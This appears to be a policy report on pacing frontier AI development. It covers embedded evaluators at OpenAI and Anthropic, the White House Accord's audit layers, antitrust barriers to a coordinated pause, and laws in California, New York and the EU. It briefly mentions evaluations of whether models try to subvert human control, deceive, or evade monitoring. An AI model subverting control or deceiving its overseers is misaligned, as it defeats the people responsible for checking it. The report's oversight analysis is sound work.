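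| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report | Narrow review that needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months, with access to agreed models and questions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
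| METR | OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and whether its monitoring recognises such behaviour | METR decides what to test in the first assessment, and the scope of the second was still under discussion in November |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks on site |

OpenAI gives its evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But it can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo's researchers may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, and OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting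 evidence they publish, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Outsiders may therefore be unable to check Apollo's conclusions.

Apollo Research stresses in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right matters because a company has more to lose from withholding information if the evaluator can say what it wasn't allowed to see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning the earlier, stronger pledge.

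Only METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei and Altman promised, and it is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of supervisors, whose procedures draw on decades of experience. Anthropic has about 5,300 people, so each METR evaluator has to follow the work of nearly 900.

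Short pilots are a bigger problem than small teams for checking limits on the pace of AI development. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a study of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour, and six weeks may be enough for that. But an evaluator checking that a company had not secretly sped up would have to stay for as long as the limit applied, since the company could otherwise wait for the evaluator to leave. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which have not yet agreed on a pace. If they did, METR would be well placed to assure each that the other was keeping to it.

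### Coordination so far

Amodei's second step needs competitors to agree, and some forms of it need government support. The companies have no antitrust exemption for talks about slowing down, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei urging companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass. Since then, the companies have agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, but not to limit how fast they develop AI.

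The companies have also kept releasing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. None of this proves that they broke a promise, since Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed pacing without naming a speed. Release dates are also a poor measure of pace, because a company can slow its training and still sell models it finished months ago, or keep researching while releasing less, as Musk suggested.

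The third step depends on governments, especially those of the United States and China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. The two governments have since moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. But he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so he is asking China to cooperate on a slowdown that he hopes will preserve America's lead.

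The size of that lead determines how much the democracies can do on their own. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research would greatly reduce the danger, but he warns that Chinese projects will overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead. Open models are about four months behind on average, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones. If China as a whole is also only about four months behind, the second step could gain only a few months without the third. Alberto believes China is much further behind, which would allow more time.

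### What the Accord contains

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

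The text fits on one page and sets out four layers of control. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force met and set dates for them, as CNA (2026) reports:

| Layer | What companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
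| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the Accord more useful than it was in September, since anyone can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin without knowing what to measure the controls against. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

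The Accord contains no penalty for missing a date or failing an audit, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it could, and Gan's model suggests that labs race harder once safety measures make racing less dangerous.

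AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form or had previously committed to them. President Biden had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord's main additions for the industry as a whole are the outside auditor and the board committee.

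Those additions would matter most at the companies that had made the fewest commitments. OpenAI already had a safety committee and Anthropic had already invited METR in, but Musk and Hassabis made no promise about evaluators when they endorsed Amodei's essay. If Google, Meta and xAI hire serious auditors by the end of the year, the Accord will have achieved something that the example set by other companies had not.

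### Who sets standards for the auditors

The Accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, how independent an auditor must be or how it should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor or single test method, and the signatories are to work out standards among themselves.

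Desai describes a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, agrees to audit only part of them and then issues a favourable report. Customers might mistake the report for a verdict on the whole system. She wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their business with the developer beforehand, explain their methods and have their work independently reviewed. Her own company sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but her objection is still sound.

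The evaluators now at OpenAI have ties to the company that could affect their judgment. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug and align its models, which is useful work but makes it a doubtful judge of whether OpenAI's controls succeed. Apollo has previously helped stress-test OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming, which gave it expertise that few others have but also a relationship it may want to keep. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods, but both OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that is too critical may not be invited back.

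Financial auditing has the same weakness, because companies pay the firms that check their accounts. Regulators compensate for it with licences, inspections of auditors and legal liability. The Accord itself imposes none of these on the AI auditors hired under it, though California has begun to set up a process for validating AI auditors. The signatories could agree to let an outside body pick auditors from a qualified list, or to rotate them, so that no auditor depended on pleasing one company.

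Auditors also need somewhere to report serious problems. The Accord has them report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of its four clauses mentions publication. INPO also kept its grades secret, but it had the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator. An AI developer's board could read a damning audit and do nothing, unless the auditor had negotiated the right to publish it, as METR has with Anthropic.

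### Whether voluntary measures are worth having

The best argument for voluntary measures is that companies can adopt them quickly. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's essay. In late October Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same measures as the Accord. When companies think dangerous agents could be a year away or less, adopting a modest safeguard now may be worth more than getting a strict one later.

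Voluntary measures are also easier to change. Anthropic has set up three levels of access for evaluators and may give SecureBio more once it has finished its review. A law written in September might have fixed the terms of access before anyone knew what an evaluator needed to see. Achiam worries about excessive tools, and IFP worries about creating a regulator that others could misuse. Both concerns are further reasons to experiment first.

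Companies also have some reason to keep their word because they share a reputation. Amodei wants every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Zuckerberg expects the Accord's audits to give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But a shared reputation rewards companies for looking careful, whether or not they are, and lets each one benefit from the others' caution.

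Critics suspect that the companies are calling for a slowdown only for appearances. After the September essay, the former Trump official David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, that would prove they were seeking "regulatory capture" or staging "an election-season psyop". Alberto mentions the theory that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. Anthropic's later six-week delay partly meets Sacks's challenge, but it also suggests that a company will give up little on its own.

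Other critics are less concerned with motives. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that it was risky to rely so heavily on self-policing when incidents will have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself, because companies now make unsafe decisions and the public bears the harm. His objection applies to the Accord, which does not change the incentive to race.

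A voluntary agreement can weaken an earlier promise, as the Accord's looser standard seems to have done to Altman's pledge on evaluators. The Accord could also make legislation less likely if Congress decides that an industry with auditors and board committees no longer needs a law. The Accord allows for laws "over time", but Trump has presented it as a case for self-policing.

The signatories could still use the Accord to address the speed of development when they write the minimum standards due on 31 January. They could have auditors record when each large training run starts, how much compute goes to automated AI research and how long each model is used internally before release. Antitrust law would probably prevent the companies from sharing these figures directly, but an auditor could keep them confidential and publish a summary later. Companies that say they would slow down if others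 did would then have some way to check whether the others had, although the audits themselves would not slow anyone down.

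## Whether antitrust law lets competitors agree to slow down

Companies that fix prices are also escaping a prisoner's dilemma. Each would undercut the others if it acted alone, and all earn more if they agree not to. American antitrust law is largely meant to keep them in that dilemma, because their customers benefit from it. If AI developers agreed to slow down, a court might treat the agreement much like price fixing, even if they made it to prevent a disaster. When Amodei asked for a waiver in September 2026, the government's antitrust officials were suspicious, and within a week subscribers had sued.

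### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains someone in some way, so the Supreme Court reads the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that competitors made an agreement and that the restraint they agreed to was unreasonable.

The agreement doesn't have to be written down, but companies that independently do the same thing have not agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers sued because the regional phone companies had all stayed out of each other's territory. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. Companies in a concentrated industry may lawfully watch each other and match each other's moves, which leaves some room for the mutual restraint in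 Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Developers that slow down at the same time could face antitrust claims even without an explicit agreement. If a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same, courts treat this as a sign of a secret agreement. Developers have said for much of 2026 that slowing down alone would hurt them, and a plaintiff would quote those statements if several slowed down at once.

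Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without asking about their motives or effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Occasionally they apply the rule of reason even to a limit on output. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied it to colleges' limits on televised football games, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers would find this exception hard to use, since they already sell their products without any such agreement.

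The law firm Holland & Knight warns that companies that agree to slow down together are in a much weaker position under antitrust law than companies that fund safety research together but each set their own timetable.

Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an unlawful slowdown gives 50 million subscribers each $1 a month less value for a year. They would lose $600 million in total, so the award would be $1.8 billion, and a court could make any one of the companies that agreed to the slowdown pay all of it.

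### Why safety failed as a defence in 1978

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners and so endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

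The Court didn't need to decide whether bidding was dangerous, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Companies therefore cannot defend an agreement by showing that competition itself does harm. Under the rule of reason, only an agreement's effects on competition count. AI developers who said that racing makes them careless would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

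Nicholas Felstead, an antitrust researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court might be more lenient about AI than the Supreme Court was about engineering in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because AI's risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The remaining difference is scale, and the Court's reasoning in 1978 didn't depend on how many people might die.

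### Coordinated pausing and its four versions

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for a joint pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
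4. Investigators study the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Testing and investigation are close to ordinary research, and a developer that stops its own model is acting alone. Antitrust problems start at the third step, when a failure at one company stops work at another. They arise again at the fifth step if competitors decide together when they may bring products back to market.

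Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses each of them, and the ratings here mostly follow his analysis:

| Version | What developers commit to | Exposure under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
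| Mutual auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Substantial, though lawyers could argue for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with each other to report failures and pause | Very high, because a court could condemn it per se |
| Legal requirement | They obey a law that orders the pause | None for obeying |

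Separate contracts would give the developers little protection in the auditor version. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same demands, including a minimum ticket price, in letters that each named all eight as addressees. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, although nobody proved they had discussed the plan, because each knew that it needed the others. Developers who signed with a shared auditor would also know that their plan needed the others. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests might at least persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. Even then, the developers would have to overcome the precedent set by the engineers' case.

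Felstead also notes that developers need commitments, notices, verification and consequences for cheating to make a pause work, but a plaintiff would use every one of these as evidence of an agreement. A pause with weaker terms would be safer legally but less likely to last.

The easiest design to defend under antitrust law is probably voluntary pausing with better information. Each developer would publish its own policy, and an evaluator such as METR would publicly report whether the developer had followed it. No developer's obligations would depend on a rival's. This would give developers some of the assurance they lack about whether rivals are following their policies, but any of them could still change its policy and race.

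OpenAI's old promise to help a safer rival raises a similar problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it also promised to start assisting the rival, and the rival would presumably have to agree to the help. Felstead thinks keeping the promise might therefore have broken the law.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies reduced the value of the subscriptions by agreeing to slow down. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which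 is very close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. They say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

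The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would probably fail. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has let competitors lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals. The four companies may therefore jointly ask the government to limit how fast they develop AI, but may not agree on a limit among themselves.

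On the public record, the claim of an agreement looks weak, because the chief executives endorsed pacing without naming a speed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given separate reasons for their slowdowns. The subscribers may also struggle to show what they lost, since new models are still coming out. Private messages could strengthen the claim if the case gets far enough that the companies must hand over documents. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had already said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. A plaintiff would want to know what they discussed, although working together on safety is not itself an agreement to slow down.

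None of the four companies commented immediately. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration. The subscribers opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The class was still only proposed at that point, and the dispute had been about who belonged in the case, not whether the companies had conspired.

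### The request for an exemption

Amodei's essay asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", or for the government to mediate them. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the idea three days after the essay. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Regulation would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy. He later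 said the combination sounded like "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, responded more politely. He suggested that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. The administration has publicly refused the exemption but hasn't ruled on a specific plan. Biden administration officials were no more sympathetic. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's post under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

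OpenAI's Lehane also said he saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to talk about safety. But most of these officials' assurances concern talking about safety, which is different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

### What the alternatives would protect

Agency guidance would be the quickest help. The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines for cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for harmless projects, such as joint research that left at least three independent efforts outside it. A pause would not have qualified, because it works only if every frontier developer joins, which leaves no independent effort. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines. Companies that share technical information about cyber threats already have the agencies' reassurance in a 2014 statement,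 and developers could probably rely on similar reasoning to warn each other about a dangerous flaw. The statement doesn't settle whether developers can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intention. Even a favorable letter states only the department's present intention. Subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue despite a letter or guidance, and neither document can overrule the engineers' case.

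The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection to joint research. Courts must judge covered research contracts under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time can limit damages to the actual loss. In the subscribers' example, the most the companies could owe falls from $1.8 billion to $600 million. The Act would probably cover joint testing and much of the investigation in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so it probably wouldn't cover the pause. Felstead proposes an amendment to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

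Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let rival suppliers coordinate medical equipment during the pandemic. Section 708 is the most useful existing tool because it could cover an actual pause, but the president would have to want one, and Trump does not.

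Informal support from the White House would not exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price argued that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave no immunity, because the companies had not gone through the formal process Congress had created. A president's signature on the White House Accord therefore may not protect whatever its signatories agree while carrying it out.

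An outside standards body could set conditions that each developer meets at its own pace. For example, it could require certain protections before the release of any model that can break into computer networks. This would slow development indirectly, and courts would normally apply the rule of reason. The 1993 Act limits damages against a standards body that has notified the government, but not against the companies that take part. If the body banned large training runs for a year, a court might treat the ban as an ordinary limit on output.

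Competitors have also abused safety standards. In 1980, steel companies that made electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with about 230 recruits, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. The Supreme Court later denied antitrust immunity to one of the steel companies. A credible AI standards body would need to keep developers from controlling its votes.

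Congress could exempt some cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law, or it could require the companies to slow down. The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with serious risks. The May 2025 draft doesn't mention agreements to stop work, so an agreement to pause might still be open to an antitrust challenge. A legal requirement to slow down would remove that risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. They would still be liable if they agreed on further limits among themselves.

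### Whether the law blocks useful restraint

Felstead argues that antitrust law is already doing harm, however a court might rule. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state officials who aren't bound by federal promises, so they may advise against even cooperation that is probably lawful. He thinks a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, and that it is also the one most likely to be illegal. He wants a narrow exemption for AI companies rather than a general one, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

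Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance or prompt review letters. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, says he thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

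Both sides can be right, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Developers can already test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and can probably share warnings about dangerous flaws. Clearer guidance would help them do more of this. But current law gives them almost no safe way to agree privately on a common rule about speed, even though Gan estimates that such a rule would reduce the danger far more than one lab's restraint.

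There is a case against letting AI developers agree among themselves to slow down. A joint slowdown could let them spend less on training while still selling their existing models, and customers would have no better model to switch to. The developers would therefore have a financial reason to exaggerate the danger they were judging. A public authority could impose the same limit without leaving that judgment to the developers, though they would still lobby over its terms.

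Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that incumbents shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology behind an antitrust waiver. A limit on the rate of progress, which is closer to what Amodei means by pacing, would protect the leader more than a ceiling on capability would. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 on some scale and a smaller rival's is 80. If nobody may go above 110, the rival can eventually catch up. If each may add only 5 points a quarter, the leader can still be 20 points ahead a year later.

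Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. An audit regime that costs $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $200 million. Lawmakers could avoid much of this disparity by applying the rules only to developers near the frontier, and by letting smaller companies catch up before any limit on growth constrains them. It would then be harder to accuse large developers that support a speed limit of trying to keep out competitors.

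## Laws that bind every developer, in force and proposed

A legislature can impose the common rule that developers can't safely agree on among themselves. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI since 2024. These laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. None limits how fast a company may develop AI, although the EU can press a company to take a dangerous model off the market. Proposals to limit speed or capability exist only in essays and in one bill that is still in committee.

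### California's three bills

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024 was the strictest of the three. It applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need more than nine months to complete that many. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

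Under SB 1047, the fine for a first serious violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases could have delayed a model until the developer's safeguards were adequate, though it set no pace for development.

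OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got several of them in August 2024. Legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and largely stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size, regardless of how people used them.

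Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on risky releases and no audit requirement. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.

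Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Unlike a voluntary policy, the law lets the state fine a company for breaking its own published framework. But the company writes that framework and can lawfully lower its standards as long as it publishes and explains the change.

SB 813 (2026) also deals with outside checks on developers. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. That would have favoured the companies, since a certificate costs much less than a large damages award. California has begun to set up a state process for validating auditors, which could make audits more trustworthy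 but doesn't slow developers down.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act lost much of its force between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. The industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and copy much of California's text. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

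Illinois's SB 315 adds the annual independent audits that California's legislators removed. Anthropic backed it, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Annual audits are still slow compared with frontier development. If a company releases a new model every three months, an auditor may not discover a dangerous shortcut until the company has released three more models.

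The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine developers. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it refuses. The Commission has asked more than 30 AI companies for information, according to Forkast.

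In 2026 the EU postponed another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Governments and companies had argued that the technical standards were not ready. The delay left the duties for general-purpose models in place, but it showed that companies can win relief from a law before it applies to them.

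| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | Largest fine | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown capability, audits, no unreasonably risky release | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Could have delayed a release |
| California SB 53 | Models over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | None |
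| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Models over 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No speed limit, but the Commission can restrict sales |

The laws in force all focus on models that reach customers. SB 53 makes large developers report on the dangers of using models internally, but the EU's Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model for months to build the next one and face few of the duties these laws impose. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, most of the danger will arise during those months.

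### What the largest fine would deter

For one of these breaches, the EU could fine a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, roughly OpenAI's current rate, at most 3% of that turnover. That is $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. Suppose the developer could release a new model a month early by skipping a legally required safety evaluation. This example assumes that its revenue is otherwise steady at $4.17 billion a month, that the early release raises revenue only during the extra month, and that serving the new customers costs nothing.

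| Rise in revenue during the extra month | Gain from early release | Chance of the full fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $417 million | 28% |
| 25% | $1.04 billion | 69% |
| 50% | $2.08 billion | Even a certain fine is too small |

If half of the extra revenue goes on running the model, the gain halves and so do the chances in the last column. A 69% chance of the full fine is then enough to offset the gain even in the bottom row. The gain is much bigger if customers stay. An early release that raises revenue by 10% for a whole year brings in an extra $5 billion, more than three times the fine.

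Losing access to the market would be a far stronger deterrent. If a fifth of the developer's sales were in Europe, a year's ban would cost it $10 billion in revenue. The Commission would find a ban hard to impose, because European companies that rely on the model would suffer too. The American fines hardly matter to a company that takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes.

A bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket's summary. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $137 million a day, so a court would have to set the fine far above the minimum for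 it to make much difference.

### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei's November essay goes beyond anything a legislature has passed. He wants Congress to cover only frontier companies, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his five principles:

1. Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
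2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help build later frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
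5. An agency would set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth principle comes closest to a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers would need 480 days to build a successor without AI. Their current model makes them twice as fast, and a new one would make them four times as fast. With the new model, they would finish in 120 days. If they had to wait 90 days before using it, they would do 180 days' worth of work with the old model and the remaining 300 in 75 days, for a total of 165 days. If the new model made research 20 times as fast, they would take 24 days without the wait and 105 with it.

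A 90-day wait would therefore limit AI to about four rounds of self-improvement a year, but it wouldn't limit how much each round added. After its wait, the faster model could build another successor of the same difficulty in 24 days. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that the wait wouldn't prevent this, but the fifth principle could if the agency set its thresholds low enough. Amodei proposes no values for those thresholds.

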